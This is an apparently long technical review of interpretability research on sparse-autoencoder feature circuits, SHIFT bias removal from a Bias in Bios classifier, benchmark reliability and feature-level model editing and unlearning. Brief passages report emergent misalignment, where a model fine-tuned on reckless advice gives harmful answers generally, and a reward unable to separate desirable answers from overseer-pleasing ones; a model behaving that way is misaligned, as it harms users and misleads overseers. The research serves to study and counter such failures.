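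The gradients were also too long, even without the weights of the embeddings and layer normalisation. Marks and colleagues compressed each one to 30,000 numbers with a random projection. Each new number is the sum of a random selection of the gradient's entries, each with a random plus or minus sign, and each entry contributes to about 32 of the new numbers. With this many numbers, gradients that were close together tend to stay close together.

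For spectral clustering, the researchers chose the number of clusters to maximise how many contained more than one context. This count is low when there are few clusters overall, or so many that most contain a single context. The rule does not measure whether the contexts in a cluster belong together. The paper reports "thousands" of circuits in total but does not give the final number of clusters for either algorithm.

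### One circuit for each cluster

The algorithm then computes a feature circuit for each cluster, using the cluster as the dataset. It uses zero ablation and the metric −log P(y|x), the loss on the actual next token. Suppose the model gives that token a probability of 0.9, which falls to 0.6 when one feature is set to zero. The loss rises from 0.105 to 0.511, so the feature's effect is about 0.41. Features that help the prediction therefore have positive effects.

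Selecting confident predictions should keep almost all harmful features out of a circuit with a node threshold of 0.4. If the loss starts at 0.3 or less, removing a harmful feature can lower it by at most 0.3, because a loss can't be negative. A harmful feature should therefore pass the threshold only because of errors in the estimates. The agreement circuits, by contrast, included features that pushed towards the wrong verb.

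Averaging over the cluster also lowers the measured effect of specialised features. A feature that matters in one example out of ten needs an effect of 4 nats in that example to average 0.4 nats.

### Cluster 382: incrementing sequences

In cluster 382, the model continues a sequence. The examples include installation instructions that have reached "Step 4" and a line of code listing the numbers from 1 to 8. A reader would probably describe them all as one skill, counting up by one.

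Marks and colleagues annotated the circuit for this cluster, using a node threshold of 0.4 and an edge threshold of 0.04. Its early features detect particular number tokens, such as "3". Later ones respond to the number in other forms as well, such as "iii" and "Three". The circuit then uses two kinds of feature in attention outputs:

- Succession features work for many sequences. They promote the next item after numbers, letters or Roman numerals.
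- Narrow induction features each work for one number. One of them recognises a repeated word whose earlier occurrence had a 3 after it, as in "Chapter 3 … Chapter", and promotes "3", "III" and "4". Another does the same for 7.

The two kinds work together, with induction retrieving the last number in the list and succession adding one to it. The feature with the strongest activation in the final layer's residual stream is specialised for turning "3" into "4" in lists where the same text precedes every item. Although the model uses part of its copying mechanism to predict "Chapter 4", the filter against repetition did not remove these examples because that phrase had not yet appeared in the text.

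Marks and colleagues describe the circuit as a union of distinct mechanisms. This description fits the induction features for different numbers, which operate in parallel, but induction and succession look more like two steps of one procedure. Either way, Pythia-70M doesn't seem to have a single general rule for counting, and the examples alone could not have shown this.

### Cluster 475: "to" before an infinitive

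The examples in cluster 475 all end with "to". They include "whether the defendant should be allowed to", "he would like Britain to" and "Reader bloggers are asked to". Marks and colleagues named the behaviour "'to' as infinitive object".

The circuit first detects verbs that often take an infinitive, such as "remember" and "require". It then divides into two pathways. One responds to words that can come directly before the infinitive, including present-tense verbs, participles and adjectives, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to a noun or pronoun between the verb and the infinitive, as in "They asked us to". The pathways remain partly separate until the last layer, where both affect the output.

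This is a clearer case of two mechanisms in one cluster, because either pathway can make the model predict "to" in a sentence where the other has nothing to respond to. It also shows that the clustering tends to group predictions by their answer.

The features are broader than the cluster's name suggests. Text that activates them includes "According to" and "This infection leads to", where "to" is a preposition rather than the start of an infinitive. At least some of the features therefore seem to detect words that predict "to" for any reason, and the cluster's examples make them look more specific than they are.

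If this account of the division is right, removing the features for intervening nouns should damage predictions like "They asked us to" and leave those like "They were excited to" mostly intact. The paper doesn't report this direct test.

### What the experiment leaves open

Marks and colleagues ran the clustering experiments only on Pythia-70M, although they also had SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They did not measure the quality of the clusters quantitatively or report faithfulness or completeness scores for the circuits, and they describe evaluating both as an important open problem. They did not edit any of the circuits. They annotated those for clusters 382 and 475 and put the rest, unlabelled, in an online browser.

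The pipeline therefore shows that circuits can be computed in bulk. The two annotated examples suggest that some of these circuits are informative, but they don't show what share of the thousands are.

### Testing whether clusters are real

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran some of the missing checks on clusters found by a related method. They studied Pythia-14M, an even smaller model, on 780,000 predictions from 13 parts of The Pile.

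Instead of gradients, they use susceptibilities. They sample many slightly altered versions of the model's weights near the trained values, then measure how the behaviour of each attention head varies together with the loss on a particular prediction:

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ_xy(w) − L(w)]

Here w is the altered set of weights, φ_C is a quantity for head C, ℓ_xy is the loss on token y after context x, and L is the average loss over all text. Subtracting L removes changes that affect every prediction alike. Each prediction gets one number per head, and predictions with similar lists of numbers should depend on the heads in similar ways.

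Gordon and colleagues link each prediction to its nearest neighbours and look for groups with low conductance:

conductance = links leaving the group / all links of its members

If a group's members have 1,000 links in total and 200 lead outside, its conductance is 0.2. A random group has a conductance near 1. The algorithm can reject a region that doesn't separate well from the rest, whereas k-means has to assign every sample to a cluster.

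This gave 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for italics are in different clusters. Others combine different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels and the researchers reviewed them. They also examined 30 random clusters and found that in most of them, over 90% of the examples fit a single theme.

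The clusters remained fairly well separated when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, so they are not just accidents of one small model. Clustering from scratch in the larger models gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, possibly because susceptibilities are harder to estimate in those models.

Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched an SAE feature from Pythia-70M. A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on the cluster's y tokens but not on those of other clusters. This is limited evidence about how the model predicted y, because the feature responds to y after the model has read it. In clusters where y is always the same token, a feature that detects that token in roughly the right context could match.

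These checks don't test whether a cluster has a single mechanism. Cluster 475 would do well on the test of themes, since all its published examples are followed by "to" for a similar grammatical reason, but its circuit has two pathways. A good theme and low conductance indicate that a cluster is worth explaining, but only interventions on the circuit can show how many mechanisms it has.

*ADAG* compares clustering algorithms more directly, although it groups neurons by their role on a set of prompts, rather than grouping predictions by their mechanism. Among other measures, it uses the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when members resemble their own group much more than the nearest other group, and close to 0 when groups overlap. With 64 groups, k-means scored 0.02 and the version of spectral clustering with the most balanced groups scored 0.19, which still implies a lot of overlap.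 The k-means groups were also much less even, with a standard deviation in size of about four times the average, compared with 0.4 times for spectral clustering. These results are a reason to check the k-means clusters of Marks and colleagues in the same way.

### Labelling features automatically

Thousands of circuits, each with dozens of nodes, are too many to label by hand. The usual automatic method is to show a language model the passages where a feature fires most strongly and prompt it to describe the feature. A second model can then use the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of some text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

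Many published labels never go through the second step. On Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the label for one feature from the first MLP block of Pythia-70M is "terms related to small-scale or specific components in various contexts". GPT-4o mini wrote it, and the page lists no score. A label this vague fits a lot of text and would be little help in interpreting a circuit.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, repeatedly test and revise descriptions of a feature instead of relying on a single one. For each proposed description, a language model writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. The system runs them through the model under study and scores the description on seven measures, including how well the two sets separate and whether a language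 model rates the description as coherent. It then proposes revisions based on the weakest scores. If descriptions with different meanings score about equally well, the system reports that the feature has several meanings.

One feature in a Gemma-2 model was initially labelled as expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but testing showed that it responds mainly to informal French. The label missed this because the French passages happened to be about technical problems.

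The overall results are less convincing. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, the last from only 60 features. But each original competed with up to four revised descriptions. With four, a random ranking would put a revised one first 80% of the time, so these percentages don't establish that revision usually helps. A fairer test would compare the original with one revision chosen in advance, on new prompts.

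The same system can also search for features. For example, it can cluster prompts in several languages by their SAE activations, then test which features are more active in one group than in the others. It recovered the language groups more reliably than standard clustering methods. This result can be checked because the prompts' languages are known, but the clusters from The Pile have no known categories to compare against. The search also starts from a person's request, such as "find features selective for Spanish text", so it doesn't replace a search for unexpected behaviours.

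Better descriptions may require different evidence as well as more testing. *ADAG* measured how far back in the text the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct get their input. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A label based on the words around each activation peak can therefore miss what caused the peak. *ADAG* instead gives the labelling models each group's measured inputs and its effects on possible next tokens.

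On eight groups of neurons from the questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions predicted the inputs about as well as human descriptions, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. They predicted the effects on the output better, with an average correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.65 for the human ones. The pipeline generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the best score, which probably explains some of that difference.

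Patel and colleagues instruct their labelling model to leave features for grammatical or structural patterns ungrouped. This makes sense for a graph about Dallas and Texas, where grammatical features mostly add clutter. But in the circuit for cluster 475, the same rule would discard the features that distinguish "excited to" from "asked us to".

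## Editing a classifier by removing features from its circuit

Marks and colleagues used SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) to edit the circuit of a classifier that had learned to tell professors from nurses by their gender. If the features in the circuit represent what people think they represent, then after those about gender are removed, the classifier should distinguish the two groups by profession. Marks and colleagues did not edit the circuits they had found by clustering text.

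A classifier will use any signal that predicts its training labels, intended or not. Most remedies need labelled examples in which the intended and unintended signals disagree, such as biographies of male nurses. Sometimes no such examples exist, for instance when the examples of each class come from a different source. Marks and colleagues also have in mind language models trained on human feedback. If the desirable answer is also the one the overseer approves of in every training example, the reward can't separate the two.

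### The biased classifier

Bias in Bios is a dataset of professional biographies, labelled with each person's profession and gender. Marks and colleagues took two subsets from it. The ambiguous set, used for training, contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set, used for testing, contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

The classifier is a logistic regression whose input is one layer's residual stream, averaged over all the tokens of a biography. The input comes from layer 4 in Pythia-70M and layer 22 in Gemma-2-2B. Only the regression is trained, in a single pass through the data, and the language model keeps its original weights.

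The test compares the same predictions with two sets of labels. Profession accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's profession. Gender accuracy is the share that would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman". A classifier that used only gender would score 50% for profession and 100% for gender, while a perfect profession classifier would score 100% for profession and 50% for gender. The Pythia classifier scored 61.9% for profession and 87.4% for gender.

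With four groups of equal size, these two figures determine how well the classifier does on people who fit the training pattern and on people who don't:

accuracy on male professors and female nurses = profession + gender − 50

accuracy on male nurses and female professors = profession − gender + 50

For Pythia, the classifier was 99.3% accurate on the kinds of people it had seen in training and 24.5% accurate on the others.

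### The four steps of SHIFT

SHIFT first computes a feature circuit for the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous set, using zero ablation to calculate the scores. The circuit had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.

A person then inspects every feature in the circuit and decides whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues did this on Neuronpedia. One Pythia feature fires on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes "husband" and "née", so they marked it for removal. Another fires on "RN" and "nurse", so they kept it. They judged 55 Pythia features and 43 Gemma features irrelevant, which left 12 in the Pythia circuit and 3 in the Gemma circuit.

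The third step sets the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs. This can also damage its ability to recognise professions, so an optional fourth step retrains the classifier with those features still set to zero. Marks and colleagues retrained only the head, again on the ambiguous set, so the classifier never saw a male nurse or a female professor.

### What the edit changed

The table gives the results on the balanced set, in percent. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy among the four groups.

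| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT + retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
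| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The skylines remove the same number of units as SHIFT, but use the balanced set to choose the units with the largest effect on gender accuracy. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set, so its accuracy is roughly what this kind of classifier can achieve with balanced data.

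In Pythia, removing the 55 features produced most of the improvement. It raised profession accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% and lowered gender accuracy from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. By the formulas above, accuracy on male nurses and female professors rose from 24.5% to 84.5%, while accuracy on the other two groups fell from 99.3% to 92.5%.

The Gemma edit also brought gender accuracy close to chance, but profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and the worst group reached only 50.0%. By the formulas, accuracy averages 74.5% for male nurses and female professors and 77.5% for the other two groups. The worst group must be in the first pair, because a group at 50% in the second would put its partner above 100%. So either male nurses or female professors are at 50%, and the other group is at 99%. The edited classifier probably assigns too many people to one profession, whatever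 their gender. Removing 43 of 46 features changes the activations a great deal, and the head still has the weights and cut-off that suited the old ones.

Retraining the head fixed this, raising accuracy on the worst group to 92.9%, almost the same as the oracle's 93.1%. This is the most impressive result in the table, because gender still predicts every label in the retraining data. Retraining could have made the head rely on gender again but didn't, so the edit must have removed most of the easily used gender information. Some may remain, because a head that can predict the labels from profession gains little from also using gender. Training a new probe on gender labels, with the features still switched off, would be a stricter test.

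### How much the comparisons show

Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing, which shows that the choice of features matters. This is a weak control, though, because only a small share of a dictionary's features is active on any token, so most randomly chosen features would have little effect on any task.

SHIFT comes close to the feature skyline on profession and gender accuracy, and Marks and colleagues conclude that their choice of features was optimal or nearly so. But this is a limited test of the human judgements, because the skyline also chooses from the features in the circuit. Any two selections of 43 features out of 46 share at least 40, and any two selections of 55 out of 67 share at least 43, so the results were bound to be fairly similar, especially in Gemma. A more revealing control would remove the entire circuit, or 43 of its features at random, and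 then retrain the head.

SHIFT's reported worst-group accuracy on Pythia is higher than the feature skyline's, at 76.0% against 62.9%, but the skyline's figure is inconsistent with its profession and gender accuracies. Those imply an average of 84.2% for male nurses and female professors and 92.8% for the other two groups. If any group were at 62.9%, the other group in its pair would be above 100%. One of the skyline's three figures is probably a misprint, unless the groups were unequal in size.

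Marks and colleagues also planned to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. One neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any token in a sentence with capital letters or numbers. The neuron skyline doesn't require interpretation, but it still did badly. In Gemma it lowered accuracy on the worst group from 18.2% to 5.6%, because the neurons that matter most for gender are also useful for profession. The neurons here are the same mixed coordinates as in the agreement experiments, so the result doesn't show how well SHIFT would work with the hidden neurons inside MLP blocks.

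The strongest competing method is concept bottleneck probing, which Marks and colleagues adapted from a method for medical images. It doesn't need an SAE. A person lists words related to the task, here 20 words including "patient", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation". Each word gets a concept vector, the model's representation of that word minus the average representation of all 20. The method then reduces each biography to 20 numbers, its cosine similarities to the concept vectors, and trains a logistic regression on those numbers alone.

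In Gemma, concept bottleneck probing reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group, far better than SHIFT without retraining. But this method trains its classifier after restricting the input, so it is fairer to compare it with SHIFT after retraining. SHIFT then did better in both models, with 92.9% against 86.7% in Gemma and 89.0% against 67.7% in Pythia. The bottleneck's low score in Pythia may come from the concept vectors, since a small model's representation of "nurse" could easily include the idea of being female.

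Concept bottleneck probing requires the user to list the concepts a classifier should use, which is easy for nurses and professors but could be hard for "an honest answer". With SHIFT, the user instead decides whether to keep each feature in the classifier's circuit. For a task that people can describe in 20 words, a gain of six points in Gemma may not justify training SAEs and inspecting 46 features, though the gain in Pythia is 21 points.

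### Limits of the demonstration

The evidence comes from one dataset and one pair of professions. Gender is also unusually easy to recognise, because it shows up in pronouns, first names and words like "husband". Many nodes in the Pythia circuit detect gendered pronouns or names.

Marks and colleagues describe SHIFT as working even when nobody knows in advance what the unintended signal is. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the people judging the features had built the ambiguous set themselves and knew that gender was the problem. In a blind test, someone who had seen only the task description would judge the features in the circuit. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary between annotators. Some features would be hard for anyone to judge. For example, a feature that responds to text about caring for others might reflect a nurse's work or the way people write about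 women.

Using the balanced set to choose Gemma's layer also favours a dramatic result, because it gave SHIFT more to repair than a typical user would find. It is less clear that this choice made the repair easier.

Marks and colleagues left Gemma's uninterpretable beginning-of-text features in place, both in SHIFT and in the feature skyline. Gender accuracy still fell almost to chance, so these features can't have contributed much to the bias. They might on another task, and an auditor following the same rule would then leave that bias in the classifier. SHIFT would also leave in any bias carried by the SAE errors, since it removes only features.

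SHIFT doesn't use the circuit's edges. It needs a list of the features that affect the classifier most, which the node scores provide. The edges could in principle help a person judge an unclear feature, for instance by showing that it gets its input from female names, but Marks and colleagues' results didn't depend on them. The results are therefore good evidence that feature scores and human descriptions are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether the graph as a whole is right.

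### From an editing method to a benchmark score

Dozens of human judgements per classifier are too slow for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) therefore automated SHIFT, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, included the result as one of eight measures of SAE quality. Marks and Rager both worked on the benchmark. As *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes it, the spurious correlation removal score is

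S = (A_edited − A_original) / (A_oracle − A_original)

where each A is an accuracy on the intended label. The score is 0 if the edit achieves nothing and 1 if it does as well as training on balanced data. It is negative if the edit makes the classifier worse.

Before retraining, the profession accuracies in the table give scores of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 for Pythia and (76.0 − 67.7) / (95.0 − 67.7) = 0.30 for Gemma. After retraining, both scores are 1.00. Gemma's low score is misleading if the aim is to remove gender, because the edit had already reduced gender accuracy to 51.5%. The score depends both on how much of the unwanted signal the edit removes and on how well the old head predicts profession from what remains.

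The benchmark also tests a single SAE at one layer, whereas SHIFT uses SAEs throughout the model. It works from stored activations without running the model again, which takes about six minutes per SAE after a one-off preparation. It also removes a fixed number of features, between 5 and 500, and Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on 20.

More importantly, the benchmark uses labels for the unwanted signal to select those features. It can rank them by their contribution to a probe trained to predict gender, or by how differently they activate on text about men and women. SHIFT was meant for cases without such labels. A high score therefore shows that a few features contain most of the gender information, but not that a person would have found them.

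### Which SAEs score best

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, the best type for removing spurious correlations was the Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to represent concepts at several levels of generality. They report that it beat other types by 30 to 40% on this task and on a measure of feature absorption, but was slightly worse at reconstructing activations. An SAE chosen only for its low reconstruction error might therefore work poorly for SHIFT.

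For most types of SAE, the score got worse as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, though the Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. Where a small dictionary has a single feature for women, a large one might have separate features for "she", for female first names and for words like "née", and removing 20 features would then miss some of the signal. If they are right, the human judge in SHIFT would also have more features to check with a larger dictionary.

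This advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute its absence to the smaller model's weaker representations of concepts like profession. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which SHIFT's results before retraining were better on the even smaller Pythia-70M than on Gemma. The set-ups differ enough that both findings could be right, but model size alone doesn't explain them.

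*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) used the score to test a change to the SAE itself. Like a transcoder feature, an SAE feature has separate encoder and decoder directions, and ordinary training lets them diverge. Across the standard types of SAE, the two directions agree well for many features but are nearly perpendicular for a substantial group. Aligned training forces the dot product of the two directions to be exactly 1 for every feature.

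On Pythia-160M, this improved the spurious correlation score at every level of sparsity. On Gemma, it helped only when more than about 110 features were active per token, and ordinary training was slightly better below that. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be selective, but the Gemma result is evidence for the opposite, since an SAE with more active features is less selective.

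In SHIFT, a person learns about a feature's encoder direction by reading the passages where the feature fires, but ablation removes its decoder direction. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, the person may learn little from the passages about what the edit removes. Looking at the tokens a feature promotes, as Marks and colleagues did, reduces this risk somewhat because those tokens depend on the decoder.

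### Language models as judges

The 2024 study also tried a language model in place of the human judge. The study selected the 50 features most associated with the unwanted signal and removed only those the model judged interpretable, which was most of them. Across SAEs, the scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81. Leaving out the judge therefore changes the ranking only moderately, which justifies doing so to make the benchmark faster. But the result doesn't show that a language model could replace the person in SHIFT, because the selection step had already identified the features associated with gender, which is the hard part of the person's job.

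The benchmark also scores each automatic feature description by how accurately a second language model can use it to predict which of 14 passages activate the feature. Ten of the passages are random and usually don't activate the feature, so always predicting "no" would be right about 71% of the time. Trained SAEs typically score between 79 and 87%, only about 8 to 16 points above that baseline.

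Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested what this judge can detect by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, so that every feature fired as before but contributed another feature's direction. The description score stayed at 0.790, while the spurious correlation score fell from 0.208 to about zero. An automated judge that sees only activating passages would therefore approve a feature for removal with no sign that removing it would have an effect unrelated to its description.

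### Doubts about the score

The shuffling test supports the spurious correlation score, since a broken SAE should fail. But the score did badly in most of Chanin's other tests, and he advises researchers not to use it.

The benchmark's scores are noisy. In one test, the same 65,000-feature Gemma SAE was evaluated five times with different random seeds. Its average score with 10 features removed was 0.174, and a difference of less than about 0.031 between single runs of two SAEs doesn't mean much. Karvonen and colleagues report a larger margin than that for Matryoshka SAEs, but the slight advantage Brzozowski and Chung found for ordinary training in Gemma may be within the noise.

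The score can also fall as an SAE trains. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each. With 500 features removed, the score declined over training, as if an untrained SAE were better. With 10 removed, it still declined for two of the four. The 2024 study found that scores improved with training on average, with 85% of the final score already reached after 20 million tokens. The two results are compatible if the score rises early and then declines, but such a measure can't show whether longer training is worthwhile.

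The most damaging test used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so that Chanin could measure how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each and built a perfect one from the true directions. With 10 features removed, 11 of the trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. The rank correlation between the score and the true quality was +0.65 with 10 features removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. When he varied the artificial data, the correlation with 10 features removed ranged from −0.10 to +0.90.

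Removing a fixed number of features may explain part of this. In a perfect dictionary, one feature might hold the whole unwanted signal, and removing 499 more would mostly destroy useful information. A worse dictionary spreads the signal over many features, so removing 500 does relatively less harm. A person using SHIFT doesn't have this problem, because their judgements about the features determine how many they remove. Chanin's results therefore cast more doubt on the benchmark's rankings of SAEs than on the original experiment. They also mean that hundreds of benchmark scores can't make up for SHIFT having been tested by hand on only one dataset.

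### Simpler probes

Researchers who have labels for a concept can train a probe directly on the model's activations, without an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared this approach with training probes on SAE features. According to Chanin, the probes on SAE features did worse than plain logistic regression when training data were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. One might expect a small set of meaningful features to help in these conditions. Chanin also cites a Google DeepMind team that found the same on a safety-related task.

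SAE features do better when a probe can use only a few inputs. Karvonen and colleagues found that features from all their SAEs clearly outperformed the same number of residual-stream coordinates, which reached an accuracy of 0.65 in Gemma. But in Chanin's tests with five features, an SAE with random weights, adjusted to have about as many active features as a trained one, reached 0.744, compared with 0.858 for the trained SAE. The random SAE therefore got about halfway from 50% to a perfect score, and the trained SAE closed less than half of the remaining gap.

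These comparisons don't settle whether SHIFT is useful, because a probe can only learn what its labels specify. The original Bias in Bios classifier is a plain logistic regression on activations. It classified people like those in its training data almost perfectly and failed on the rest. No better method of fitting the same labels could have revealed that gender was irrelevant, and that information came from the person who inspected the features.

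However, anyone who suspected that the classifier relied on gender could supply the same information with less work, by deleting names, pronouns and words like "husband" from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on what was left. Marks and colleagues' table doesn't include this baseline. It might have done well for gender, because much of the signal is in a short list of words. SHIFT is more useful when nobody suspects the signal beforehand, or when no list of words would capture it, and those cases still need an experiment.

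## Editing models that generate text

SHIFT changed what a classifier could read from a language model, without relying on text from the edited model. Editing a model that generates text is riskier. Each word it writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a small disturbance can grow. The edited features also take part in many other tasks, which the circuit for one behaviour does not show. A proper test therefore measures both the targeted behaviour and the abilities that the edit should leave unchanged.

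### Three kinds of edit

The simplest edit changes feature activations while the model runs. For a chosen set S of features,

x′ = x − α · Σ fᵢ(x)·vᵢ, summed over the features in S

where x is the activation, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. With α = 1 the edit ablates the features, with α = 0.5 it halves them, and with α = −1 it doubles them. The weights don't change, so the edit lasts only as long as somebody runs the extra code. Anyone with a copy of the model can leave it out.

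Projecting the feature's direction out of the weights makes the change permanent. For a direction v of length 1, every matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

W′ = W − v·(vᵀW)

Once the biases are edited in the same way, no block can add anything along v. The edit is saved in the model file and adds no computation at run time, but it no longer depends on whether the feature is active.

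In the earlier three-dimensional example, the activation was (1.4, 2.2, 1.0), and one of its two features had direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and activation 2. Ablating that feature subtracts (1.2, 1.6, 0) and leaves (0.2, 0.6, 1.0). The result still has a component of 0.6 along the feature's direction, which later layers could still use. The other feature contributes 0.48 of this because its direction overlaps with the first, and the bias and error together contribute 0.12. Projection removes the activation's entire component along the direction, which is 2.6, and leaves (−0.16, 0.12, 1.0), so it also removes part of the other feature.

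It is also possible to apply the projection only during fine-tuning. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span an unwanted concept, the training run replaces each activation h at the chosen layers with

h′ = h − V·Vᵀh

and updates the weights to lower the loss on the new task. The backward pass goes through the same projection, so the gradient that reaches h has no component along the concept either. After training, the projection comes off. What persists is a set of weights that the model learned without access to the concept at those layers. The concept itself is still in the model, so this edit controls what the model learns next and doesn't delete what it already knows.

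### Keeping a concept out of fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced this approach, concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), in 2025 to address unintended generalisation. For example, a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested CAFT as one of several baselines for a new method. In each of nine set-ups, the training data showed a trait that the model should learn together with one that it should not. In one set-up, Qwen2.5-7B trained on reckless extreme-sports advice in French, and the aim was for it to answer in French without becoming harmful in general. Both traits carry over to new prompts, so a method that simply stopped the model from learning or generalising would fail the test.

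On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two traits than the best methods. Riché and colleagues propose a method that does the opposite of CAFT. It attaches a small set of extra weights that already produce the unwanted trait, so training pushes the rest of the model less towards that trait. The extra weights are discarded after training. The method worked well in each of three set-ups where no prompt could reliably bring out the unwanted trait. CAFT was only slightly better there than inoculation prompting, which tells the model to show the trait during training and was among the weakest methods.

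Riché and colleagues report wide confidence intervals, and the trade-offs varied a lot between set-ups. One plausible reason for the gap is that CAFT has to remove every direction through which the model could learn the trait, because training can use any it misses.

*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a preprint by a single author, compared ablation at run time with ablation during training. The model had learned to produce content that its training data warned against. Setting four SAE features to zero while the model wrote left the rate of that content at 88%. Fine-tuning with the features held at zero cut the rate to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. The author argues that other pathways compensated at run time, and that only a change to the weights could affect them all.

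That explanation may be right, but the author chose the four features because they were more active in the relevant contexts, which doesn't show that they caused the behaviour. Multiplying them by 2 or 5 had no significant effect either, as expected if they did very little. In that case, the fine-tuning could have removed the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the features. A control run of the same fine-tuning with nothing ablated would settle this.

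CAFT requires someone to name the unwanted concept. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this by deriving the concept's direction from the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. It then alters the gradients so that training doesn't link the concept to the task, while keeping the concept available to the model. This combines automatic discovery with editing, but it edits a single direction rather than a circuit.

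### Removing knowledge

In other experiments, researchers use SAE features to remove knowledge from a model, which is called unlearning. They often measure unlearning with multiple-choice questions. The WMDP benchmark covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and MMLU covers general academic subjects. Both offer four answers per question, so random guessing gives a score of about 25%.

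*AbsTopK* (2025) describes an automatic version of the test for comparing SAEs. The test sets selected features to negative values whenever they fire, then reports the best result on WMDP's biology questions among the edits that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99. That figure must be relative to the unedited model, since small models score far below 99% on MMLU. The threshold prevents an edit from scoring well by broadly damaging the model, but it can't detect damage to abilities that multiple-choice questions don't measure.

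**Editing the weights.** *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) presents PISCES, a method that removes features from a model's weights. An MLP block's output is the sum of one fixed vector per hidden neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation. An SAE trained on these outputs can therefore also split each neuron's vector into features. An algorithm finds the features for a concept, such as Harry Potter, by looking for those that promote or suppress related tokens, and a person checks the results.

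Let m be the strength of such a feature in one neuron's vector, and M its greatest strength in any neuron of the block. PISCES edits only neurons with m ≥ τ·M, and for them it makes the replacement

m → −μ·M

It then rebuilds the vector from its features and writes it back into the model. With M = 4, τ = 0.5 and μ = 1, a neuron with m = 3 changes to −4, and a neuron with m = 1 does not change. This is more selective than the plain projection, which would change every neuron.

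The table gives average results for eleven concepts, as percentages of the original model's performance. RMU is a fine-tuning method that pushes activations on the target text towards a random direction. "After relearning" is accuracy on the target concept after the edited model has trained on more text about it, excluding passages that answer the test questions.

| Model and method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after relearning |
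|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, the two methods perform almost equally except on the relearning test, where PISCES does much better. But even with PISCES, accuracy on the target returned to about half its original level in Gemma and two thirds in Llama. The training text didn't contain the answers, so much of the knowledge must have survived the edit. PISCES changes only the MLP blocks, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that attention heads may store some of the knowledge.

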